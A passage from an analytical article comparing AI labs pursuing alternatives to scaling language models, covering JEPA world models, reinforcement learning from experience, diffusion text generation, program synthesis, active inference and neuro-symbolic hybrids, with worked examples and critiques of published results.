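| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

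These are good results for a model that had no training data from either laboratory, no reward and no task-specific training, but they rest on only ten trials per task in each laboratory. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. That may be due to chance or to the two intermediate photographs that people supplied for the longer task, one of the grasped object and one of the object near its destination. The system switched from one photograph to the next on a fixed schedule.

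V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos needed four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates. Leaving out the pixels reduces the compute needed for prediction, which is a real advantage, but the unequal searches make it hard to tell from this comparison which model predicted better.

LeCun's main complaint about LLMs is that they can't plan, but the experiment is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action moved the hand by at most about 13 centimetres. People did the longer-range planning when they chose the intermediate photographs. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that looking further ahead is hard, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options per step, a ten-step plan has ten billion possibilities. The researchers also tried several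 camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

### What later tests of JEPA found

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) provides the best evidence that predicting representations helps. The experimenters paired several already trained video encoders with identical predictors and used them to plan simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer. Planning almost always succeeded with the two V-JEPA encoders but usually failed with encoders trained to reconstruct pixels or contrast examples. On a task that the predictors had not trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about nine tenths of their success rate, while one rival completed 5 of 40 attempts and another completed none. The encoders' original training data also differed, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

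Other tests gave less favourable results. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that planning success dropped sharply for most world models after mild changes to things like colour, size or background. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) found the same weakness in a JEPA model when the changes had nothing to do with the task. This weakens the case for the approach, whose main claimed advantage is that it ignores irrelevant detail.

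Differences in how the encoders were trained may explain the conflicting results. V-JEPA's encoders were trained on an enormous variety of video, whereas both of the less favourable studies used LeWorldModel, a compact model that learns its encoder and predictor together. If that explanation is right, robustness depends at least as much on broad data as on the JEPA objective, and LeCun's alternative to scaling language models would also need scaling. V-JEPA 2 does improve with scale, but slowly, as increasing its encoder from 300 million to a billion weights raised its average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.5 percentage points.

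Scaling JEPA is a riskier investment than scaling an LLM because its loss is a poor measure of progress. Each encoder learns the scale of its own representation, so a model could halve its loss by halving every value in that representation, without predicting any better. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) corrected for this and still found that accurate next-step prediction was a poor guide to planning success. It also found that changing only the test's random seed could shift a model's success rate by up to 26 percentage points. Many improvements that JEPA papers report from single runs are smaller than that.

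A standard JEPA predictor also outputs only one future. A cup balanced on the edge of a table may fall or stay where it is, and a planner should account for both outcomes. *VJEPA* (2026), which is distinct from Meta's V-JEPA, proposes predicting a probability distribution over future representations so that the planner can do this.

Almost none of this evidence is AMI Labs' own. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, the company launched without a product or a research result, and it still had no product in June 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, had warned that it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months. The closest thing to a preview of its work is VL-JEPA, an image question-answering model that LeCun and some future AMI engineers published in December 2025. It reportedly matched the best models of slightly larger size with 2.85 times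 fewer decoding operations. That saving is useful, but conventional models already do this task well.

### World Labs and the appearance of things

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs in San Francisco, also says that AI must learn about space and physical objects. Her company has also raised $1 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. But she means something different by a world model than LeCun does. In a June 2026 essay she wrote that such models learn how light falls on a surface and "how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured", visual detail that a JEPA model would largely discard.

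Both choices suit their purposes. World Labs' first product is for creative professionals and architects, who want to look at the result, while a robot only needs to locate the garden path.

Li divides world models into three kinds. Renderers produce convincing images, simulators reproduce the physical structure of a world so that robots can train in it, and planners predict what a robot should do. She considers renderers the most commercially viable today, but says they can't be trusted to teach robots much, because a video of a flame can be beautiful and physically impossible. Commercial success for World Labs would therefore show that people will pay for generated spaces, but it wouldn't settle whether LeCun is right about planning. Investors still put the two companies in the same category, and LeBrun predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world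 model to raise money.

### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from the results of their own actions, whereas a world model trained on video learns from recordings. Radical Ventures lists the company among those that have raised at least $1 billion in a single round.

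Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that LLMs have used up most of the high-quality human data that could improve them, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They also object to the common practice of basing rewards on a person's rating of an answer before anyone has tried it, because a system trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or heart rate for a health assistant, and they want agents to keep learning over months or years.

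Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If two attempts out of ten succeed, training can make the steps in those two more likely. If all ten fail, the system gets no signal about which came closest. A system that starts without human knowledge may therefore take a very long time to make progress on a hard problem.

Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is strong evidence that experience can add to human data, but it isn't evidence that experience can replace that data, because AlphaProof began with a language model already trained on text. Developers of LLMs also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so Ineffable disagrees with them partly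 about how much to rely on it.

The approach is weakest where nobody can check the answer quickly and correctly. Radical Ventures' examples of feedback are winning at Go, solving an equation and getting a molecule to bind. A computer can check the first two exactly. A simulation of molecular binding is approximate, so a system that trains on it long enough may find molecules that bind only in the simulation. Laboratory experiments would correct this but are far slower. Heart rate is easy to measure, but it responds to many things besides the assistant's advice.

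Radical Ventures names Reflection AI as another company betting on reinforcement learning, while Mint described Reflection's $2 billion round as funding for an open-source model. A company can do both, but it is hard to tell from its fundraising which idea it is testing.

### Core Automation and learning after release

An LLM can use new information in its context window, but its weights normally stay fixed after release. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. In January 2026 he was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Tworek says he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there.

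Continuing to train a network on new examples with gradient descent doesn't work well, because the network can lose what it learned before. A network that multiplies its input by a single weight, and has learned to turn 2 into 6, has a weight of 3. If new examples pair 2 with 10, gradient descent will move the weight to 5, and the network will get the old examples wrong. A large network has room for both the old skill and a new one, but the loss on new examples doesn't penalize forgetting the old one. Researchers call the problem catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but keeping and repeating old data takes more storage and computation as the data accumulates.

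Some published work on world models shows the benefit of updating. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a model that adjusts itself during use when its predictions don't match what happens. On a task of pushing objects with unfamiliar shapes, this nearly doubled the planning success rate, and it didn't hurt performance in familiar settings where the model was already close to its best. The NYU Center for Data Science feature *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a similar method, which LeCun helped develop, for coping with changes such as different lighting or a lighter object. However, adapting to one new situation is easier than the continual learning Tworek wants, which requires a model to go through thousands of such changes and still remember the first.

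The data target is also very ambitious. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for data, which has an exponent of 0.095, cutting the data a hundredfold raises the loss by about 55 percent. Core Automation would need a method that avoids nearly all of this increase. It would also have to state the task and level of skill to which the reduction in data applies. A model that learned a new board game from a hundredth as many games might still need as much text as before to learn English.

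Even so, the claim is easier to test than most in this field, because anyone could train the new model and an ordinary transformer on the same small dataset and compare them. The long-term plans that The Decoder reports, including self-replicating factories and terraforming planets, are not a reason to expect a particular result.

### Inception and writing in parallel

Inception makes the most modest claim of the group. It accepts text as training data and objects only to generating text one token at a time.

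Generating text one token at a time is slow mostly because the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Hardware that reads three terabytes per second needs about 47 milliseconds to read all the weights once, so a 200-token answer takes more than nine seconds, and the processors are idle for much of that time.

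During training, a diffusion model learns to restore passages that developers have corrupted by hiding or replacing tokens. To write, it starts with a block of noise or blanks and improves all the positions at once, over several rounds. If 20 rounds are enough for 200 tokens, the chip reads the weights 20 times instead of 200, and the answer takes about one second.

In its technical report *Mercury* (2025), Inception reported speeds of 1,109 and 737 tokens per second for two coding models on Nvidia's H100 chips, and said their quality was comparable to that of LLMs designed for speed. The models are transformers, so they work well with existing chips and much of the existing software.

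A diffusion model that fills in many positions at once can choose words that don't fit together. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that chooses both words independently might write "New Angeles". Later rounds can fix the error, but each extra round makes the model slower. The financial saving may also be smaller than the gain in speed suggests. A busy company can serve many users each time a chip reads the weights, which lowers the cost per user of sequential writing, while a diffusion model has to do calculations for the whole block in every round.

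A faster model can try more answers in the same time, which might make it more capable in practice. But diffusion doesn't give a model knowledge that its training text lacked. Even if Inception succeeded completely, LeCun's and Silver's complaints about learning from text would still apply.

### Logical Intelligence and searching for an answer

Logical Intelligence objects to generating answers one token at a time for a different reason. According to Radical Ventures' summary, supporters of energy-based models say this method is structurally unsuited to problems whose answers must be verifiable. They prefer to search for a whole answer that has low energy because it satisfies the problem's constraints.

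Suppose the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and differ by 4. One suitable energy function is

$$E(x, y) = (x + y - 10)^2 + (x - y - 4)^2$$

which is zero only when both conditions hold. A guess of (5, 5) has an energy of 16. The slope shows that raising $x$ and lowering $y$ will reduce it, and a step of 0.25 times the slope leads to (7, 3), where the energy is zero. This is gradient descent again, but here it changes the answer, whereas in training it changes the weights. The search can revise any part of the answer at any time, and the final energy shows whether the constraints hold.

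In this example a person wrote the energy function. Exact solvers for such problems have existed for decades, and a neural network adds little except perhaps speed. When a network learns the energy function from data, the approach is useful for more problems but no longer guarantees a correct answer, because the network may give a wrong answer a low energy. V-JEPA 2's planner shows this on a small scale. Its learned energy is the distance between the predicted result and the goal, and in one reaching test that Assran and colleagues plotted, the lowest energy lay in the right direction but at about half the correct distance. The robot could recover because it took a new picture after every movement. Someone who asks for a finished proof or a circuit design has no such chance to correct an error unless a separate program checks the answer.

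If such a checking program exists, an LLM can use it too, by drafting an answer, running the check and trying again if it fails. "Structurally unsuited" is therefore too strong a description of LLMs with access to tools. To show an advantage, an energy-based model would have to find correct answers more often, or with less computation, than an LLM using the same checker. The fairest test would use problems too large for exact solvers and give both systems the same computing time.

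## New laboratories that replace neural networks or gradient descent

The laboratories that want to replace neural networks or gradient descent are small compared with those that only want to train networks differently. Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million, about a sixth of AMI Labs' first round. Ndea has 15 people, according to its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator. VERSES AI built a game-playing agent without a neural network, then gave up AI research in June 2026 because it was short of capital.

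### Ndea and the shortest program

François Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for deep learning, and designed ARC, a set of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. He left Google after ten years and founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

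Chollet objects to the form in which neural networks store what they learn. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls an LLM "a big parametric curve", meaning an adjustable function that training bends until it passes close to the data. Ndea wants to explain the data with a program instead, and to make that program as short as possible. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-generated summary of a podcast interview from March 2026, connects this aim with the minimum description length principle. The principle is to choose the program $P$ that minimises

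$$L(P) + L(D \mid P)$$

where $L(P)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $L(D \mid P)$ is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to explain in the data $D$.

Suppose the data is a string of 1,000 zeros and ones that alternate except in three places. Copying out the string takes 1,000 bits. A program that generates the alternating pattern might take 60 bits, and recording the position of each exception takes another 10, because ten bits are just enough to identify one position in 1,000. The total is 90 bits. A longer program could have a clause for each exception, but if each clause takes 25 bits, the total rises to 135. The principle therefore favors the shorter description, which treats the exceptions as noise. If the exceptions had followed a pattern, a single clause could have covered all three and might have reduced the total.

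Short programs are also less likely to fit data by luck. There are at most $2^{60}$ programs of 60 bits but $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so hardly any of those strings can be produced by a 60-bit program. When a program that short does reproduce the data, it probably captures a real regularity, which is why Chollet expects symbolic models to need less data and generalise better.

However, the length of a program depends on the language. "Alternate" is a short program only if the language makes alternation easy to express. Computer scientists have also proved that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every possible set of data, so researchers have to settle for short programs in a restricted language. Céline Hocquette of Ndea has worked on this version of the problem. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) cites an earlier paper of hers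 on learning minimum-description-length logic programs from noisy data.

### The search problem

Even a restricted language allows a great many programs. If the language has 20 primitives (basic operations such as "sort the list") and a program is six steps long, there are $20^6$, or 64 million, candidates. A computer that tests a million per second would finish in about a minute, but it would need about 130 years to test all the twelve-step programs.

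A neural network can guide the search by using the examples to rank the possible next steps. If it leaves three plausible choices per step, only $3^6$, or 729, six-step programs remain. For twelve-step programs, about 531,000 remain, and searching them takes half a second.

This method's weakness is that the guide can discard the right step. If it keeps the right step 95 percent of the time at each step, the correct program has a 74 percent chance of surviving six steps and a 54 percent chance of surviving twelve. A guide that learned from familiar puzzles will probably make more of these mistakes on unfamiliar problems, which are the ones Ndea cares most about.

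Chollet calls the method he is looking for symbolic descent. Ordinary gradient descent won't work because programs have no smooth slope, and replacing one primitive can turn a nearly correct answer into nonsense. A symbolic equivalent would need another way to tell which edits bring a program closer to the correct one. Neither Summify's account nor Envisioning's glossary entry, *Symbolic Descent*, includes an algorithm that an outsider could test. According to Summify, Chollet put the chance of success at around 10 to 15 percent. Those odds may still attract investors, who accept high valuations for other long shots.

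It isn't clear how far Ndea intends to move away from deep learning. At its launch, Ndea called program synthesis and deep learning "equally important", and Turing Post described the two as complementary. In February 2026, *Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea* (Hocquette, 2026) advertised one job in search guided by deep learning and another in symbolic reasoning. But in April Ndea quoted Chollet as saying he was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself". These statements are compatible if neural networks guide the search but the finished program contains none, as with the rule for sniffing mice that NEAR discovered. Ndea's approach would then be a hybrid, and would become a replacement for deep learning only if symbolic descent could work without the neural guide.

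### A programming language learned by gradient descent

The most detailed recent experiment connected with Ndea uses gradients throughout. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI). Clément Bonnet, one of the four authors, works at Ndea, and he and his coauthors thank Chollet for early conversations.

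NLI consists of two neural networks. The first reads a few input-output pairs and writes a program as a sequence of tokens, in a language of its own that it learned during training. The second executes the program on a new input, one token at a time. If the program doesn't reproduce the examples, NLI revises it by gradient descent while keeping the weights of both networks fixed.

Tokens are separate symbols, so this revision would normally have no gradient to follow. NLI gets around this by letting each position in the program hold a mixture, such as 70 percent of one token and 30 percent of another. The search can change those proportions smoothly. It then gradually forces each position towards a single token.

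The main tests used lists of 20 items. In one, the models trained on shifting a list by one to five places and then had to shift lists by six to ten. In another, they trained on shifts of seven to nine places and were tested on shifts of one to three. In a third, they had to combine two operations they had trained on only separately. Every model got at least 95 percent right on tasks like those in training. The table shows their accuracy on the new tasks.

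| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer given the examples as input | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| The same, with extra training on each task's examples | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Earlier program network, with gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| NLI, first guess only | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| NLI, with gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

NLI had learned one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two. In its programs, it expressed the unfamiliar shift of eight by using the first token four times and the second twice. When the researchers removed the separate tokens or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on new tasks fell to between 1 and 5 percent.

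This is good evidence that a neural network can benefit from a program-like structure, but it doesn't show that program synthesis needs little data. Each model trained on about 51 million tasks (100,000 batches of 512, perhaps with repeats), mostly to learn how to move items along a list. NLI needs few examples of a new task only after that training. The models it was compared with were also small networks trained on the same tasks, so their scores don't show how a commercial LLM would perform.

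On DeepCoder, a harder benchmark of short list-processing programs, NLI was competitive with a hybrid trained on the correct programs. It did better than the earlier program network on longer programs and new combinations of concepts, but worse when concepts came in a different order. NLI's language cannot yet express a choice between two branches, or an operation such as "add $k$" for any $k$. Macfarlane and colleagues acknowledge that its search also takes a lot of computation.

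### AXIOM and active inference

VERSES AI bet on active inference, an approach associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who was the company's chief scientist. An active-inference agent keeps a probabilistic model of its world and acts to reduce expected surprise and uncertainty. It plans by simulating several sequences of actions and scoring each on its expected reward and on how much the agent would learn.

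*AXIOM* (2025) introduced an agent of this kind that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It has no neural network and uses no gradient descent. Its model of a game has four parts:

- The slot model groups pixels into objects and describes each as a coloured blob with a position and a size.
- The identity model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to the next.
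- The transition model keeps a library of simple motions, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left. All objects share this library.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion comes next from the object's type, the nearest other object, the distance between them and the player's action. It also predicts the reward.

AXIOM models a ball that reaches the paddle as switching from one simple motion to another, so it doesn't need a single complicated equation for the whole path.

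AXIOM learns mostly by sorting observations into groups and averaging them. If four objects of one type have an average width of 10 pixels and a fifth is 15 pixels wide, the new average is 11. The actual update also tracks uncertainty. When an observation is too unlikely under every existing group, AXIOM starts a new one. Every 500 frames, it looks for groups to merge. If it has lost points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging those events can lead it to predict the same loss anywhere along the bottom edge.

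The table compares AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game to learn and play, and the scores are averages over ten runs. The last column shows AXIOM's results without the part of its planning score that rewards learning.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the learning bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
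| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had a higher average score than both DreamerV3 and BBF in six games, tied for the highest in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. Those last two averages don't fit the paper's claim that AXIOM scored higher or on par in every game, but its leads in Gold and Hunt are far too large to be due to chance. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, and took less time per step than DreamerV3 but more than BBF.

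The last column somewhat weakens the case for active inference. Removing the learning bonus raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The bonus sends the agent to places where it will learn something, even if it loses points there, and 10,000 steps may be too few to make up the lost points. AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from its model of objects.

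The researchers built much of that model into AXIOM. It starts with the assumption that the screen contains separate objects that move in simple ways and interact when they are close, while BBF and DreamerV3 have to discover this from the pixels. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions. VERSES also designed the games, which have single-coloured shapes and smooth paths. It said that Atari games have accidental quirks that interfere with testing object-based models. Designing the games this way is a sensible way to study whether built-in knowledge helps, but it makes the results poor evidence that AXIOM would beat deep learning on games that someone else chose.

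A neural network with similar built-in knowledge would have been a fairer opponent than DreamerV3. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara) describes a neural world model that also divides scenes into objects. DreamerV3 also wasn't the strongest neural agent available. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent that earned 69.66 percent of the maximum reward in a survival game after a million steps, compared with 53.2 percent for DreamerV3.

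VERSES AI sought an outside check on AXIOM. It advertised normalised scores of 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3, and said that an independent laboratory had validated the results. Soothsayer Analytics (2025) assessed AXIOM's theory, its performance and the comparison with DreamerV3, in a report that VERSES hosts on its website. The assessment covered the same ten games, so it can support the scores but can't show that AXIOM works in other settings.

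### How VERSES ran out of money

In January 2026 VERSES cut about half its staff. Stockwatch's *Verses AI slashes work force in half* (2026) listed the company's market value at 14.3 million Canadian dollars. The founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, left in February (VERSES AI, 2026). In April the software company Prodigii licensed AXIOM and another VERSES product for an initial $350,000, according to VERSES AI's *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (2026). VERSES terminated the ten-year agreement two months later.

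VERSES AI ended its AI research in June, citing its limited capital, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue (VERSES AI, 2026). Friston resigned, and by the end of the month the interim chief executive and the finance chief had resigned too (VERSES AI, 2026).

VERSES ran out of money before it could turn its research into a business. Its collapse is weak evidence about whether active inference works, because the company never had the means to test AXIOM on anything large. AMI Labs raised a billion dollars before it had a result, but investors declined to fund VERSES's next step even though they could examine a published paper, public code and an outside assessment.

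Research on active inference continues outside the company, mostly on small problems. *JAXbounce* (October 2026) offered a Pong-like game as a benchmark for extending the method beyond low-dimensional environments.

### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, also builds knowledge of objects into its system. Its design is based on a theory that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists of many similar columns, each of which learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it senses it.

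The project's software, Monty, imitates this with "learning modules". A module might receive input from a visual or touch sensor that covers one small patch of a mug at a time. As the sensor moves, the module stores each feature and its position, such as a curved surface and an edge eight centimetres above it. After enough movements, the module has a three-dimensional map of the mug.

To recognise an object, the module starts with many hypotheses about what the object is and which way it is facing. A curved surface fits a mug, a bowl and a ball. If the sensor moves up and finds a rim, the module can rule out the ball, and if it finds a handle, the module can rule out the bowl. Several modules can work at once and vote, so they need fewer movements.

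Monty learns by adding points to its maps, so it doesn't need gradient descent. Because each object has its own map, learning a new object doesn't overwrite the map of an old one. This avoids the catastrophic forgetting that Core Automation is trying to overcome in neural networks.

In 2025 the project reported that Monty could recognise simulated household objects, work out their orientation, and keep learning new ones with little computation. These results support the design for rigid objects, but it is much less clear what the equivalent of a map would be for a legal argument or a sentence. Hawkins theorises that the neocortex applies the same mechanism to abstract ideas, but these experiments didn't test that.

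### Flapping Airplanes and the data gap

Flapping Airplanes, whose investors include GV, Sequoia and Index, is trying to build models that learn from less data. It estimates that people are between 100,000 and a million times more data-efficient than current models, The Decoder reports. The company has not committed to a method, but it is considering new loss functions and might replace gradient descent altogether.

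A rough calculation gives a figure near the low end of the company's range. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in 146 million words over 20 years. An LLM trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 100,000 times as much text.

The two learners receive different kinds of data, though, and acquire different skills. The person also spends those 20 years seeing, touching and moving, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The LLM learns dozens of languages and far more facts than anyone could remember. The ratio shows that some kind of system can learn from much less text, but it doesn't measure how much better an algorithm could do on the same data.

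Nothing in the known behaviour of LLMs suggests that such an improvement would be easy. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, cutting the training data by a factor of 100,000 would roughly triple the loss. A cut that large is well outside the range they measured, so the actual increase could be different.

Replacing gradient descent would be harder than changing the loss function, because gradient descent gets so much information from each example. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass and gives the slope of the loss for every weight. Testing weights one at a time to get the same slopes would take about a billion forward passes in a network with a billion weights. Genetic algorithms, which mutate many weights at once and keep the variants that do better, get only a single score from each trial.

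AXIOM and Monty avoid this problem because they don't have the same kind of weights. AXIOM can update itself by averaging because its designers chose parts for which the best update has a simple formula. Nobody has found a similar formula for a network that can write an essay. Chollet thinks the imbalance partly reflects funding, and he suggests that genetic algorithms could produce comparable breakthroughs with similar investment, according to Summify. That is possible, but a larger budget would not remove the difference in information per trial.

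### Who may claim a hybrid's success

Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods have produced more impressive results than systems that drop neural networks entirely. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that hybrids are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly in applications that need structured knowledge and explanations. They do not think scaling is enough, and they point out that large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols.

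They also call the field a "broad church", which makes their thesis hard to test. If the field includes every LLM that can run code, even companies that plan to keep scaling have already accepted the thesis. A stricter version would be that, for the same budget, improving the symbolic part of a system helps more than enlarging the network.

One way to assign credit within a system is to remove each part and test what is left. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that derives every consequence it can from a diagram. When the engine can't find a proof, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The full system solved 25 of 30 test problems and the engine alone solved 14, so both parts deserve substantial credit.

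AlphaProof's symbolic proof checker can't find proofs itself, but without it the language model would have had no reliable reward to learn from. Because both parts are essential, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

AlphaProof and a later version of AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, writing proofs in ordinary language without a formal checker. AI systems therefore don't need a symbolic component while solving competition problems, although the 2024 systems used one. Formal proofs still have the advantage that a machine can verify them.

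Chollet faced a similar question about o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him speculating that o3 searches for a chain of thought that describes how to solve the task, and that such a chain is a kind of program. That would resemble the program search Chollet had been advocating. But in another passage, quoted in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he pointed out that these programs are natural-language instructions that only an LLM can carry out. They can't be run and checked like computer code. So o3 on its own is still deep learning under the definition of a hybrid used here, even if Chollet's guess about its search is right.

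In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave LLM-based coding agents a few examples of worked reasoning and had them write symbolic solvers for program synthesis. The finished solvers, which used no LLM, solved 84.7 percent of a hard set of problems, compared with 68.4 percent for LLMs that could use extra computation on each problem. Combining the two raised the score only to 85.8 percent. The result can count in favor of symbolic methods or neural networks, depending on whether credit goes to the finished solvers or to the LLM-based agents that wrote them.

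The finished solvers favor symbolic AI, since they are more accurate and cost nothing in LLM fees to run. But LLMs wrote them, which removes some of the manual work that made expert systems expensive. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using deep learning to build symbolic tools than for abandoning it. The solvers also worked in restricted languages, so the result may not extend to problems where nobody knows which primitives to supply.

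### The size of the tasks

The systems that differ most from deep learning have succeeded on the smallest tasks. AXIOM plays games made of a few coloured shapes, and Monty identifies household objects. NLI, which keeps neural networks, rearranges short lists. Flapping Airplanes is still at the research stage.

LLM-based agents edit files and run tests in real software projects, and the same underlying model can translate a contract or answer a question about chemistry. According to Summify, such agents had also saturated the second version of Chollet's own ARC benchmark by March 2026. Chollet says they succeed at coding because a computer can check the results, and he doesn't take that success as proof of greater general intelligence. Even if he is right, computers can check a great deal of useful work.

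This gap doesn't prove that the alternatives would fail at a larger scale. Far more money and engineering have gone into LLMs, and AXIOM learned Gold and Hunt faster than the two deep learning agents did. But success at a small scale is a reason to expect success at a large one only if performance keeps improving as the system and the task grow. LLM developers had early evidence of this from scaling curves. The closest evidence among these systems comes from NLI, whose accuracy at combining operations rose steadily as the researchers allowed more search. That result covers one kind of task, and NLI still depends on gradient descent.

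*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) notes that AXIOM's assumptions about separate objects, sparse interactions and simple motion suit arcade games. But AXIOM's coloured blobs would describe a cat in a photograph poorly, because the cat has many colours, no fixed outline and legs that move separately. The *AXIOM* paper proposes that later versions learn their basic assumptions from data instead of receiving them from engineers. AXIOM would then lose some of its head start over BBF and DreamerV3, and a new comparison would have to count the data used to learn those assumptions.

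## The case for concentrating on deep learning

Richard Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with David Silver, thinks that built-in assumptions like AXIOM's become a handicap. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge. He listed objects and space among the ideas that researchers should stop building into AI systems.

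The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), called it perhaps the most influential essay in the history of AI, and said that people use it to justify scaling up LLMs. A full argument for concentrating research on deep learning needs more than the essay provides:

1. General methods that use more computing power beat hand-built knowledge in the long run.
2. Computing power keeps growing.
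3. Deep learning keeps improving as developers give it more computing power.
4. Effort spent on other approaches is therefore mostly wasted.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, though the Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that encoded facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced detectors that researchers had designed by hand.

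He attributes the pattern to the length of research projects. Computing power barely changes over a project's lifetime, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve results. Suppose such knowledge improves results as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would, but complicates the program so much that it can't benefit from faster machines. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, a general method will catch up in less than seven years and then pull ahead.

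The four cases are real, but Sutton picked them, and a fair test would also include general methods that failed, such as artificial life. Evolving programs requires hardly any knowledge of the problem and can use as much computing power as anyone will pay for, yet the approach faded. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

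Sutton's lesson is also a case for search and learning in general, not for neural networks specifically. It counts against AXIOM and Monty, which have objects built in, but not against a large-scale search for programs. Even the convolutional networks he praises for computer vision have some knowledge of images built in.

### Sutton's doubts about LLMs

Sutton isn't sure that LLMs are an example of the bitter lesson, which their developers cite. They use enormous amounts of computation, but also enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to one that relied on it less.

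Patel asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that this could work in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into it. He pointed to AlphaZero, which improved on its predecessor, AlphaGo, without using any human knowledge of Go.

Go is an unusually favourable case for Sutton, because a computer can play millions of games and determine who won each one. AlphaProof started from a language model and succeeded, so it is closer to what Patel had in mind. Sutton would answer that mathematics is different from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. That distinction is reasonable, but it means his claim applies to fewer cases than "always" implies.

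### What more computing power can buy

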